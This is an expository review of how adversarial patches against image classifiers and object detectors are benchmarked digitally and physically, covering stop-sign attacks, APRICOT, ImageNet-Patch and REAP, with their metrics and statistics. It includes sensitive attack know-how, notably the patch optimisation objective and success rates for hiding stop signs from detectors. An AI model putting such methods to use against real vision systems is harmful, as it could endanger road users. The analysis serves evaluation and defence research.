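# Digital benchmarks for physical-world adversarial patches

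## What a patch benchmark measures and why field trials are scarce

An adversarial patch is a localised pattern, usually printed, that makes a computer vision model err when it appears in the camera's view. The attacker optimises the pattern against a model, prints it and fixes it to an object, without needing access to the camera or its software. To measure how often patches work, researchers run either a physical evaluation, in which they photograph a printed or on-screen patch in a scene, or a digital evaluation, in which they use software to add the patch to an image. A patch benchmark is a shared set of images and scoring rules, nearly always for digital evaluation, and its usefulness depends on how well its results predict what printed patches do.

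In the standard example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a sign classifier read it as Speed Limit 45. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier misread it in all 15. Then they filmed it with a smartphone from a moving car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph. The classifier read Speed Limit 45 in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It was a small network that knew 17 types of American sign, so these figures are out of date for current models, though the test method is less dated.

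### Three ways to fool a detector

A classifier receives a picture of one thing and names it. For the road-sign tests, the experimenters cropped the sign out of each photograph by hand. When they cropped it more loosely, at random, the average rate of Speed Limit 45 readings fell to 70%. A car can't rely on hand cropping, so it needs an object detector, a model that searches a whole image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported in 2017 that signs made to fool a classifier did not fool two standard detectors.

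Patches made for detectors did better. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) attacked YOLO v2, a fast detector of the period. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position, a probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold. It then removes near-duplicate boxes. The patch therefore has to work on every box that might detect the object, wherever the object is in the frame.

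Attacks on a detector can have different goals. A hiding attack pushes every score for an object below the threshold, so the detector doesn't report it. A label-changing attack leaves the box in place but changes its label, as the stickers changed the classifier's label. A creation attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist. Eykholt and colleagues hid a real stop sign from YOLO v2 in 202 of 236 indoor video frames (85.6%) by covering it with a full-size poster. Their creation attack, which used stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, made the detector report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

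The confidence threshold is adjustable and changes the result. The researchers ran YOLO v2 with a threshold of 0.1. They also ran the videos through the Faster R-CNN detector, in an implementation whose default threshold was 0.8. Hiding an object is much easier at 0.8, because the attack only has to lower the detector's confidence below 0.8 rather than below 0.1.

### Counting a success

Testers score a detector by comparing its predicted boxes with the true ones, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 50 pixels to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so the IoU is one third. Under a common rule that requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the detector has missed the object, even though its box covers half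 of the true one.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real objects that the detector misses or misclassifies. The attack success rate (ASR) is meant to isolate the patch's part in those misses. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark that draws patches onto photographed road signs, define it as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of signs detected without the patch and missed with it}}{\text{number of signs detected without the patch}}$$

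where a wrong label also counts as a miss.

Suppose a test set holds 100 signs and the detector finds 80 of them without the patch. With the patch, it misses 20 of those 80 but happens to find 2 of the 20 it had missed before. The ASR is 20 out of 80, or 25%, and the FNR rises from 20% to 38%. For the same run, a tester who reports the rise in FNR will give 18 points, and one who carelessly credits the patch with every missed sign will report 38%.

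Published studies differ in how they count successes. In their 2017 road-sign work, Eykholt and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle and gave the patched sign the label the attacker wanted. In their detector study a year later, they divided the number of frames without a detected stop sign by the total number of frames, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. Whether a study counts any error or only the intended one can matter as much. One of the 2017 patches, on a right-turn sign, produced the intended label from 11 of 15 positions (73.33%). The classifier gave other wrong labels from the remaining four, so counting all errors raises the rate to 100%.

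ASR and FNR both depend on the confidence and IoU thresholds the tester sets. Mean average precision (mAP) depends less on that choice. For each class, the tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step and records precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP averages it over classes and usually over several IoU thresholds. A strong hiding attack lowers mAP because recall falls sharply. A creation attack can lower mAP without hiding anything, because phantom boxes lower precision, so a tester cannot tell from a drop in mAP alone whether the detector missed real objects or reported phantom ones.

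A recent example, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), has only one class, people. It still attacks YOLO v2, for comparison with earlier work. It treats the detector's own output on clean images as the truth, so the clean score is 100 by construction. The best patch cut that score to 16.28 in a white-box test, meaning that the researchers had full access to the tested model while making the patch. On YOLOv5x, a newer and larger detector not used in the optimisation (a black-box test), the same patch left the score at 77.83. A patch of random pixels lowered YOLO v2's score to 92.23, so a little of the damage came from covering part of the person. Without such a control, that damage would be counted as an effect of the pattern.

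All these measures count images or frames. A car would normally act on a run of frames, perhaps by majority vote. System-level success, such as a car that shows no stop sign, has to be measured separately. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their posters could defeat a complete control system.

### Optimising the patch

Early attacks altered one image to fool one model, and they tended to stop working once the camera moved. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation over Transformation (EOT) as a remedy. The attacker optimises for the average effect over many random changes of view. For a patch the objective is, in the form that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use with small changes of notation,

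$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\sum_{j} L\big(f(x_j\oplus t(\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the patch, the x_j are training photographs, t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set T (rotations, shifts, changes of size or brightness), and ⊕ means pasting. The loss L is small when the model f gives the output y* that the attacker wants. At each step the computer draws a new transformation, pastes the transformed patch into the photographs, and adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the loss.

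Attackers often add two penalties. The non-printability score grows as the patch's colours differ more from those a printer can reproduce. Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low makes the pattern smoother, which helps it survive at a distance.

These devices shape the patch but do not validate the test, a distinction Yuan and Zhang (2026) make explicitly in *AdvScene*. Testing can become circular. If the attacker trains a patch on random rotations and brightness changes, and the tester pastes it into new images using the same set of changes, a high score shows that the optimisation worked. Effects outside that set, such as glare or blur, are missing from both training and testing. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues addressed this problem in training by adding real photographs of the sign, taken from many positions, because synthetic transformations might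 miss physical effects.

### What a field trial costs

A physical evaluation avoids that circularity and is the more faithful test, but it is laborious. Someone has to print the patch at full size, mount it, photograph the object with and without it from each position, and repeat the process in different light. Testing three patches in three sizes, from four distances and three angles, in two kinds of light takes 216 set-ups, not counting controls without a patch. A white-box test of a new model also requires printing a new patch. For driving, Yuan and Zhang add that dense repetition over many camera paths is hard to reproduce and often unsafe.

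Trials therefore stay small, and frame counts make them look larger than they are. The 236 frames behind the 85.6% figure came from a few seconds of video of one sign in one room. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 236 frames provide far less information than images of 236 separate signs would.

Small samples also leave wide margins of error. If a patch fails in all of 20 independent trials, its true success rate could still be almost 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies printed decals seen by a camera looking almost straight down, reports a success rate of 0.121 in simulation and only an upper bound of 0.133 in the physical trial. These results are compatible, but the paper concludes that its physical sample was too small to show whether a gap between simulation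 and print exists.

Pooling many small trials would help if they were comparable, but Hingun and colleagues point out that papers differ in angle, light, distance and sometimes even the printer. In the 2018 detector study, the poster attack hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of indoor frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames. On Faster R-CNN, the rate fell from 85.9% indoors to 40.2% outdoors. If a change of place can lower the success rate by 46 points within one study, a difference of 20 points between two laboratories with different cameras is very weak evidence that one patch is better.

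The 84.8% reported in 2017 and the 85.6% reported in 2018 are similar, but they measure different things, so the second result does not replicate the first. The 2017 figure is the share of frames filmed from a moving car in which a classifier gave the cropped sign one particular wrong label. The 2018 figure is the share of frames filmed indoors over the last 30 feet in which a detector reported no stop sign.

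Bagley and colleagues tried to make physical trials repeatable. They showed each patch on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45° to either side. Every patch then appears in the same place at the same size on a subject that does not move, and swapping patches takes little effort. However, using a screen leaves out the ink and paper errors that a field trial would include. Even with these controls, patch performance varied erratically from one distance to the next. They also tested their patches physically against black-box models but omitted the results because they were not good enough to report. The paper does include their digital black-box results, which were strong for some models. Failures of this sort are missing from published trials, so a benchmark checked only against those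 trials will look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its rendering.

### Kinds of test

Several methods are compromises between a formula and a field trial. The crudest is random pasting, in which software places the patch at a random spot in a photograph, regardless of what is there. Per-object rendering fits the patch to a particular object in the photograph, as REAP does by matching the slant and lighting of each road sign. A simulated world, such as the driving simulator CARLA, generates the whole image. A reconstructed scene, as used in AdvScene, is a three-dimensional model built from photographs of a real place, into which the tester inserts the patch. The last method uses stored photographs of printed patches, and APRICOT, with about 1,000 images, is the main public set.

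| Kind of test | What stays real in the image | What the tester can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random pasting | The photograph under the patch | The patch, its size, position and rotation |
| Per-object rendering | The object, its surroundings, the camera's view and the light | The patch, its size and its place on the object |
| Simulated world | Nothing | Camera, weather, light, traffic and patch |
| Reconstructed scene | The look and layout of one real place, as far as the model captures them | The patch and the camera's position, distance and angle |
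| Photographs of printed patches | Everything, including ink and lens | Only the model under test |

Labels in the literature are not always this strict. Yuan and Zhang group REAP and APRICOT as "real-capture" benchmarks. REAP's photographs are real, but software added the patches, so a study of whether digital results predict physical ones should count REAP as digital and APRICOT as physical.

ImageNet-Patch is a benchmark built by random pasting. Pintor and colleagues optimised ten patches against three image classifiers at once, each meant to make a classifier label any picture as one class, such as a banana, a sock or an electric guitar. They pasted each patch into the same 5,000 photographs, producing 50,000 test images. The patches measure 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area, with random rotations of up to 22.5° and random shifts of up to 68 pixels from the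 centre. Because the patches are ready-made, testing a new model requires no optimisation, and Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models.

The benchmark measures three quantities: accuracy on clean images, accuracy with the patch, and the share of images that the model assigns to the patch's intended class. For ResNet18, one of the three models used to make the patches, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 28.9%, and 43.1% of images were assigned to the intended class. GoogLeNet, which had the same clean accuracy but was not used to make the patches, fell to 46.9%, with only 9.0% of images assigned to the intended class. The classifiers tested date from 2022 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The figures still show that ready-made patches were much weaker against models that had not been used to make them, so a model that appears robust on this benchmark can still be vulnerable to a patch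 made for it.

Pintor and colleagues call the result an approximate, preliminary evaluation, which is fair. They also describe the patches as readily applicable in the physical world because the optimisation covered rotation and shift, but the dataset contains no printed patches and so offers no evidence for that. Each patch is pasted onto a photograph at a random position, so it doesn't lie on a surface in the scene, fall into shadow or darken at dusk.

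### What it means for two tests to agree

A claim that a digital test "matches" physical results can mean at least three things. Level agreement means both tests give about the same success rate. Rank agreement means they put attacks, models or defences in the same order. Condition-by-condition agreement means they give about the same success rate within each range of distance, angle or light, as well as on average.

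Invented numbers show how these come apart. Three patches go through one physical trial and two digital tests:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trial | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Digital test X | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Digital test Y | 21% | 22% | 23% |

Test X ranks the patches correctly but overstates each one's success rate by at least a factor of two. Test Y is within 3 points of every success rate but ranks the patches in reverse order. X could be used to choose among defences, but Y would be better for estimating how often a printed patch will succeed on the road.

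Test Y matches Patch B's average physical success rate, but it could still be wrong at every distance. Suppose half the physical photographs were close and half distant, and the patch succeeded in 44% of the close ones and none of the distant ones, while test Y gave 22% at both ranges. Both averages would be 22%. The same problem appears in a comparison by Yuan and Zhang between a printed patch and a warped flat patch pasted into the image. The average success rates were 51.72% for the pasted patch and 45.26% for the printed one, a seemingly tolerable difference, but in close views from a steep angle they were 59.85% and 0.19%.

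The averages can also differ when the two tests agree at every range. If both tests give 60% close up and 10% far away, but four fifths of the digital images are distant and four fifths of the physical ones are close, the digital average is 20% and the physical average is 50%. This gap comes entirely from the mix of distances, so comparing only the averages would wrongly suggest that the rendering is at fault.

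Rank agreement is weak evidence when a trial compares few patches. Three patches can be ranked in only six ways, so a digital test with no predictive value would match the physical ranking one time in six.

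## The APRICOT photographs of printed patches

Checking digital scores against physical ones properly requires many patches tested both ways. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, supplied 60 in *APRICOT* (2019). They made the patches, tested them digitally, printed them, and had volunteers photograph them in public places.

### Making and photographing the patches

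The APRICOT patches are creation attacks, meant to make a detector report objects that aren't there. The team attacked three detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs of everyday objects. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and SSD and RetinaNet, which do both in one pass. For each detector, the team made a round patch and a square patch for each of ten COCO classes: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase.

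APRICOT optimised its patches by Expectation over Transformation, pasting them into COCO photographs at every rotation and at sizes from 5% to 50% of the image. The transformations did not include shear, so none of the pasted patches appeared as if seen from the side.

The team printed the patches on matte card with a Canon photo printer. The square patches measured 10 inches a side and the circular ones 10 inches across. The SSD patches were 256 by 256 pixels and the others 600 by 600, but the team assumed this difference would not matter at the printed size.

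In summer 2019, 20 volunteers took the photographs with their phones. Each received three random patches and was asked to photograph them in at least five public places, indoors and out, from various distances and angles. They took 1,011 photographs, each showing one patch, with 10 to 42 photographs per patch and a median of 15. Twenty people with three patches each makes 60, so each patch appears to have had only one photographer. A patch's high score may therefore reflect how its photographer took the pictures, such as from close up, rather than the strength of the patch.

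Three annotators judged the viewing angle of each photograph in MITRE's *APRICOT* by eye, as near head-on (under 5°), angled (5° to 45°) or severely angled (over 45°). All three agreed on about 70% of the photographs, and the team used the most common answer for the rest. By that count, 39.1% are near head-on, 59.5% angled and 1.5% severely angled. The card is visibly bent in about a quarter of the photographs. The annotation files include all three angle judgements and a flag for bent cards, so a tester can separate those cases.

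### What counts as a fooling event

Braunegg and colleagues count a "fooling event" when the detector reports a box at the patch with a confidence above 0.30. The box must have an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch's box and be no more than twice its size. The size limit keeps the detection of a bench from counting when the patch is lying on it. The box can have any label for an untargeted event, but for a targeted event it must have the label the patch was made to produce. The score is the share of photographs with at least one event.

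An IoU threshold of 0.10 is lenient, since a box wholly inside the patch qualifies if it covers at least a tenth of the patch. The team chose this value because patches often trigger a cluster of small boxes, and they found that raising the threshold to 0.50 lowered the scores only slightly.

A more serious weakness is that the test has no control. The volunteers did not photograph the same scenes with a plain card, so the adversarial pattern may have little to do with an untargeted event. Detectors often labelled the square patches televisions, books or kites, and the round ones frisbees or umbrellas, which suggests they may have been responding to shape. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, found stronger evidence when they used the photographs to test defences. Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported objects where one defence had painted the patch black. With another defence, which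 masks the patches it finds, SSD's untargeted rate rose from 0.315 to 0.437. A conspicuous flat shape is evidently enough to cause some of these detections. This should affect the targeted rate less, though a detector might occasionally mistake a plain round card for a clock.

### Digital and physical scores side by side

For the digital evaluation, the team pasted each patch into 15 random COCO photographs, at random positions and rotations and at sizes from 5% to 25% of the image. Each detector's set of 20 patches therefore has 300 digital images, compared with 331 to 344 photographs. The team ran all three detectors on every image, giving nine pairings of patch set and detector. The rates below are out of date for current detectors, but the comparison between the two tests is still useful.

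| Patches made for | Tested on | Targeted: digital | Targeted: photographs | Untargeted: digital | Untargeted: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Faster R-CNN | SSD | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| SSD | SSD (white-box) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
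| SSD | RetinaNet | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| RetinaNet | SSD | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet (white-box) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Digital success rates do not match the levels measured in photographs, where all but one are lower. The best white-box result, for Faster R-CNN, falls from 0.50 to 0.17 for targeted events and from 0.89 to 0.43 for untargeted ones. RetinaNet's own patches do worse, with a targeted rate of 0.39 on screen and 0.03 in print. The exception is SSD patches tested on Faster R-CNN, which produced the intended label more often in photographs (0.14) than digitally (0.08).

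In untargeted attacks, the photographed patches keep a fairly consistent share of their digital success rate on each detector: 46% to 55% on Faster R-CNN, 37% to 45% on RetinaNet, and only 23% to 29% on SSD. An attacker who knew the share for a given detector could roughly estimate physical success from a digital score, but finding that share requires a physical trial. The targeted rates show no similar pattern.

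### Does the digital order predict the physical order?

Braunegg and colleagues say that the correlation between digital and physical results gives an attacker "some confidence" that a patch developed digitally will work in the real world. They don't report a coefficient, but the nine pairings are enough to calculate one. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. With n items, and d the difference between an item's two ranks,

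$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the untargeted rates, the squared differences add up to 24.5, so ρ = 1 − 147/720, or about 0.80. For the targeted rates they add up to 42.5, and ρ is about 0.65. (Both values are arithmetic on the nine published cells, with tied cells sharing a rank. An exact correction for the ties changes them by less than 0.002.)

The correlation of 0.80 is weaker support for the claim than it looks, because the nine cells are not independent. Each photograph appears in three cells, once for each detector. Much of the agreement also comes from SSD, which is hard to fool in both tests. Its three photographic untargeted rates are the lowest in the table, and its digital rates are three of the lowest four. Over the six cells without SSD, the correlation falls to 0.43 for untargeted events and 0.26 for targeted ones. Six items in random order would reach 0.43 or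 more about one time in five.

The digital test identified the detector that was hardest to fool, but this is of limited help to an attacker, who can choose the patch but rarely the victim's detector. For untargeted events, the group of patches that did best in the digital test also did best in the photographs, for every detector. This was true even for RetinaNet, which was fooled more often by the Faster R-CNN patches than by its own. But RetinaNet's rates in the photographs were 0.34, 0.30 and 0.29, too close to establish an order with about 340 photographs per group. For targeted events on RetinaNet, the detector's own patches ranked first in the digital test and last in the photographs, though the physical rates again differed little, by only two percentage points.

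These comparisons also use averages over 20 patches, whereas an attacker prints one. A better test would rank all 60 patches individually, which is possible because the public annotations identify the patch in every photograph. Even then, a patch's score would partly reflect its photographer's habits.

### The photographed patches were much smaller

Besides printing, the digital and physical tests differ in patch size. The patch covers 5% to 25% of the picture in the digital images, but generally about 2% in the photographs. With a typical phone lens, a 10-inch square fills 2% of the picture from roughly a metre and a half away, 5% from about a metre, and 25% from less than half a metre. The digital test therefore resembles a series of close-ups, and it uses sizes and rotations that the team had already optimised the patches for. If the training sizes also refer to area, most photographs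 show a patch smaller than any used in training.

Patch size strongly affects these attacks. Braunegg and colleagues call a patch small if it covers less than 10% of the image, medium from 10% to 20%, and large above that. Only 310 of the 900 digital patches are small, compared with 947 of the 1,011 photographed ones. For Faster R-CNN patches tested on Faster R-CNN, the digital targeted rate is 0.07 for small patches, 0.64 for medium ones and 0.83 for large ones. The difference in sizes alone would therefore lower the average for the photographed patches.

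Comparing small patches with small patches changes the result:

| Faster R-CNN patches on Faster R-CNN | Digital | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, all sizes | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Targeted, small only | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Untargeted, all sizes | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Untargeted, small only | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The targeted drop becomes a rise. If the digital test had the same mix of small, medium and large patches as the photographs, its targeted rate would also be lower than theirs, at about 0.09 against 0.17. Most of the untargeted drop remains. With the same mix, the digital rate would be about 0.80 instead of 0.89, so the difference in patch sizes accounts for only about a fifth of the 46-point fall.

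This pattern holds fairly well across the table. Among small patches, seven of the nine targeted rates differ by no more than 4 points between the two tests. In the other two cases, both tested on Faster R-CNN, the photographed patches did better. The headline rate for RetinaNet's own patches fell from 0.39 to 0.03, but the rate for small ones fell only from 0.05 to 0.01. Small patches seldom produced the intended label in either test, so printing could not lower their success rate by much.

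It also undermines the team's description of digital performance as an upper limit, before real-world effects reduce it. That may be true for a given patch at a given size, but the digital averages don't set a limit for a physical test that uses other sizes. The higher success rate in the photographs, 0.15 against 0.07, is weak evidence that printing helps. It compares about 50 successes in 333 photographs with 7 in 100 digital images, and a few strong patches, or a few photographers who framed them favourably, could produce the difference.

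For untargeted events, however, small photographed patches achieve 26% to 55% of the digital success rate, depending on the pairing, so the digital test still overstates the physical rate by about a factor of two or more. The rank correlation between digital and physical rates over the nine small-patch cells is about 0.84, slightly higher than before, and about 0.6 without SSD. The modest support for the attacker's "some confidence" therefore doesn't depend on the difference in size bands.

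The size bands are too coarse to show what causes the rest of the gap. Even a small digital patch covers 5% to 10% of the image, several times more than the typical photographed patch, so some of the loss attributed to ink, light or focus may be due to distance. Running the detectors on digital patches that match the size of each photographed patch would test this, and the annotations give the sizes needed.

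Input resolution may explain why SSD loses the most. Detectors shrink a 12-megapixel photograph before they process it. OpenVINO's reference page *ssd_mobilenet_v1_coco*, which appears to describe the same SSD model, lists an input of 300 by 300 pixels. At that resolution, a square patch covering 2% of the image is about 42 pixels wide. The same patch would be about 90 pixels wide for RetinaNet, if MITRE used the version with a 640 by 640 input described in OpenVINO's *ssd_resnet50_v1_fpn_coco*. SSD's white-box targeted results fit this explanation. The published rates imply that about 17 of its roughly 20 successes came from the 34 photographs in which the patch was medium or large.

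Those close-up photographs are too few to show how larger printed patches behave in general. Faster R-CNN patches, for example, appear at medium size in nine photographs and at large size in two. All eleven produced the intended label on Faster R-CNN, but they may show only a few different patches. One entry for the two large-size photographs must be a mistake, because it gives RetinaNet a targeted rate of 1.0 and an untargeted rate of 0.0, although every targeted event is by definition also an untargeted one.

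### What a fixed set can still test

The photographs remain useful for testing a new detector or defence on patches that were physically printed and photographed, and Braunegg and colleagues used them to try out methods of finding patches. But researchers can add a new patch to the photographs only by pasting it in digitally, a limitation that Hingun and colleagues also criticise. A detector released today is therefore tested on patches made for detectors designed between 2015 and 2017. As with ImageNet-Patch, a detector that scores well may still be vulnerable to a patch made specifically for it.

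Later results show how much the choice of detector matters, even within one family. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which added exact outlines of the patches to the dataset, tested another COCO-trained version of Faster R-CNN on the 138 photographs that MITRE set aside for development. The targeted rate was 7.97%, or 11 photographs, which showed only six different patches.

Ma and colleagues used the other 873 photographs in 2025, with versions of the three detectors from a different software library. They report targeted rates of 0.171 for Faster R-CNN, 0.017 for SSD and 0.059 for RetinaNet, and untargeted rates of 0.589, 0.315 and 0.368. They describe the attacks as white-box, though MITRE had optimised the patches against other builds of these detectors. All three untargeted rates are higher than MITRE's white-box results of 0.43, 0.20 and 0.29. Part of the increase may be because their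 stated counting rule omits the limit on the size of the detected box. Neither later study included a matching digital test, so they add no evidence on whether digital scores predict physical ones.

Digital and physical results cannot be compared at steep viewing angles, because only 15 photographs are severely angled and the digital test has no slanted patches. Braunegg and colleagues report that severely angled patches caused the most untargeted events "by a large margin". For Faster R-CNN's own patches, the rate is 0.78 at severe angles and 0.42 head-on, but the 0.78 comes from seven of nine photographs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97%. Only one of the five severely angled photographs of RetinaNet patches fooled Faster R-CNN. The results cannot be compared by lighting condition either, because the annotations do not record the light in each scene.

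Filming a blank placeholder makes it possible to change the patch while keeping the scene fixed. Armory, a software platform for testing models against attacks, describes a set of videos from the CARLA simulator that contain a green screen and a record of the lighting. Software can replace the green area with any patch and adjust it to the light, but the inserted patch is digital rather than printed.

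## How REAP places a patch on a photographed road sign

REAP lets a tester try different patches on the same road sign in a real street photograph. For each sign, Hingun and colleagues stored the positions of a few points on its edge and two numbers that describe its brightness and contrast. Software uses these to draw any new patch onto the sign with roughly the slant and lighting that a printed patch would have had there.

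### The photographs and their labels

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of 20,000 street-level images from around the world. Vistas includes a segmentation mask for each sign, marking its pixels. However, it puts all traffic signs in a single class, which is too coarse for drawing patches because the software needs each sign's shape, such as a triangle or an octagon, and its real size.

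A second collection, the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, sorts signs into more than 300 classes but has no masks. The team trained a classifier on this dataset and used it to label the signs in Vistas. The classifier was about 98% accurate on the Traffic Sign Dataset's validation images. After checks and corrections, the team had 14,651 labelled signs in 8,433 photographs.

The benchmark comes in two versions. REAP-S groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size: circles, triangles, upside-down triangles, squares, pentagons, octagons, two sizes of diamond, and three sizes of rectangle. The main version, REAP, uses the 100 most common classes of the second collection, because most of the others had fewer than ten examples. REAP is slightly smaller than REAP-S because some signs fitted none of the 100 classes.

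The team checked the shape labels by hand. For the 100 classes, software compared each label with the sign's verified shape and, where they conflicted, tried the classifier's next most likely answers. This check cannot catch a mix-up between signs of the same shape, such as a 50 km/h limit labelled as 60. Such errors should have little effect on attack success rates, because a correct detection won't match the wrong label even before the patch is applied, so the sign is left out of the calculation.

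In the 2022 version of the paper, "REAP" referred to a benchmark with only the 11 shape classes. In 2023, Hingun and colleagues renamed that set REAP-S and gave the old name to the new 100-class set, so a "REAP" score from the 2022 version is a REAP-S score.

The classes also differ greatly in size. In the shape version, 7,971 signs (54%) are circles and only 133 are pentagons. In a plain average over classes, each pentagon counts about 60 times as much as each circle.

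### Patch sizes in inches

Many digital tests set the patch's size as a share of the image or the object. REAP-S sets it in inches, which is closer to the attacker's problem, since an attacker prints a sheet of a certain size and sticks it on whatever sign is available. But a photograph doesn't show how big a sign is, because a small sign nearby can look the same as a large one farther away.

Hingun and colleagues therefore gave each shape class one standard size from the United States Department of Transportation's guideline for expressways. The last column here is calculated from those sizes.

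| Sign class | Assumed size | Share covered by a 10 × 10 inch patch |
|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 458 × 610 mm | 23% |
| Square | 600 × 600 mm | 18% |
| Circle | 750 mm across | 15% |
| Octagon | 915 mm across | 9% |
| Large rectangle | 915 × 1,220 mm | 6% |

The same patch covers a share of a small rectangular sign four times as large as its share of a large one, so a difference in attack success between two sign classes may be due more to how much of the sign is covered than to how well the detector recognizes each sign.

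Signs of the same class also vary in size. American stop signs are 24, 30, 36 or 48 inches wide, depending on the road, but REAP-S treats them all as 36 inches, so it draws a 10-inch patch at 10/36 of the sign's width. On a 24-inch sign, the drawn patch corresponds to a print 6.7 inches across, and on a 48-inch sign, to a print 13.3 inches across. The patch's area therefore ranges from 44 to 178 square inches, instead of the nominal 100.

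The photographs also come from many countries, which have their own standard sign sizes. American sizes are an especially doubtful guide for the circular signs, which make up over half the set but are rare on American roads. This uncertainty about size matters for a claim that a 10-inch patch hides a certain share of signs, but it matters little when comparing two detectors on the same signs, since both are tested on the same drawn patches.

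### Fitting the patch to the sign

The geometric transform gives the flat patch the position, size and slant of the sign. Hingun and colleagues worked it out from the segmentation mask alone:

1. Software traces the edge of the mask to get a contour.
2. It takes the convex hull of the contour, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around it. This fills in notches left by a branch in front of the sign or by a careless mask.
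3. It fits an ellipse to the hull, because a round sign looks elliptical from the side. If the ellipse fits badly, the sign isn't round, and the software fits a polygon instead.
4. It compares the fitted shape with the classifier's label and flags any mismatch for a person to inspect.
5. It picks out the keypoints, which are the points used to line up the patch. On a polygon these are four chosen corners, and on a circle they are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

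The researchers then checked all the annotations and corrected mistakes. This was necessary because a convex hull can fill a notch in a sign's outline but can't restore a corner hidden behind a lorry.

Each keypoint corresponds to a known point on a flat, front-on drawing of the sign, which the team calls the canonical sign. A perspective transform carries a point (x, y) on that drawing to a point (u, v) in the photograph:

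$$u=\frac{ax+by+c}{gx+hy+1},\qquad v=\frac{dx+ey+f}{gx+hy+1}$$

Each keypoint gives two equations, one for u and one for v, so four keypoints are exactly enough to solve for the eight unknowns, a to h. The denominator makes the far side of a slanted sign appear smaller than the near side.

Setting g and h to zero removes the denominator and leaves an affine transform. It can stretch, turn and skew the patch, but it keeps parallel lines parallel, so the far side doesn't shrink with distance. It has only six unknowns, so it needs only three keypoints. REAP uses it for triangular signs because they have three corners and no obvious fourth point.

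Circles also get an affine transform, although they have four keypoints. These keypoints are the ends of an ellipse's axes, which lie symmetrically around its centre, so an affine transform can map the matching four points of the canonical circle exactly onto them. Only one perspective transform fits four such points, which means the software must find the affine one. Because circles and triangles make up about 64% of the signs in REAP-S, the automatic procedure produces an affine fit for most of the benchmark, except where someone corrected the keypoints by hand.

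The loss is small at normal viewing distances. When a sign 600 mm wide is turned 45° away from the camera, its near edge looks about 9% taller than its far edge from 5 metres, and about 2% taller from 20 metres. On a sign 50 pixels high, 2% is one pixel.

### Matching the light

A patch file can contain pure white, with a pixel value of 1, and pure black, with a value of 0. A white area on a road sign at dusk might have a value of only 0.5 in the photograph, so a patch pasted in unchanged would seem to glow. REAP corrects this with a relighting transform that applies two numbers to every pixel of the patch P:

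$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness. The software collects the red, green and blue values of all the pixels on the photographed sign into one list. β is the 20th percentile of the list, the value that a fifth of the entries fall below, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. The software uses percentiles instead of the darkest and brightest values because a few noisy pixels could determine those extremes. The 2022 version of the paper used the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is a second reason not to mix its scores with later ones.

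Suppose the two percentiles on a dim sign are 0.15 and 0.55. Then α is 0.40 and β is 0.15. White in the patch file becomes 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.55, black becomes 0.15, and a middle grey of 0.5 becomes 0.35. Pure red, with channel values of (1, 0, 0), becomes a duller red of (0.55, 0.15, 0.15). Two neighbouring pixels that differed by 0.5 in the file now differ by 0.2. Relighting can weaken an attack because it reduces the pattern's contrast, in this case to 40% of the original.

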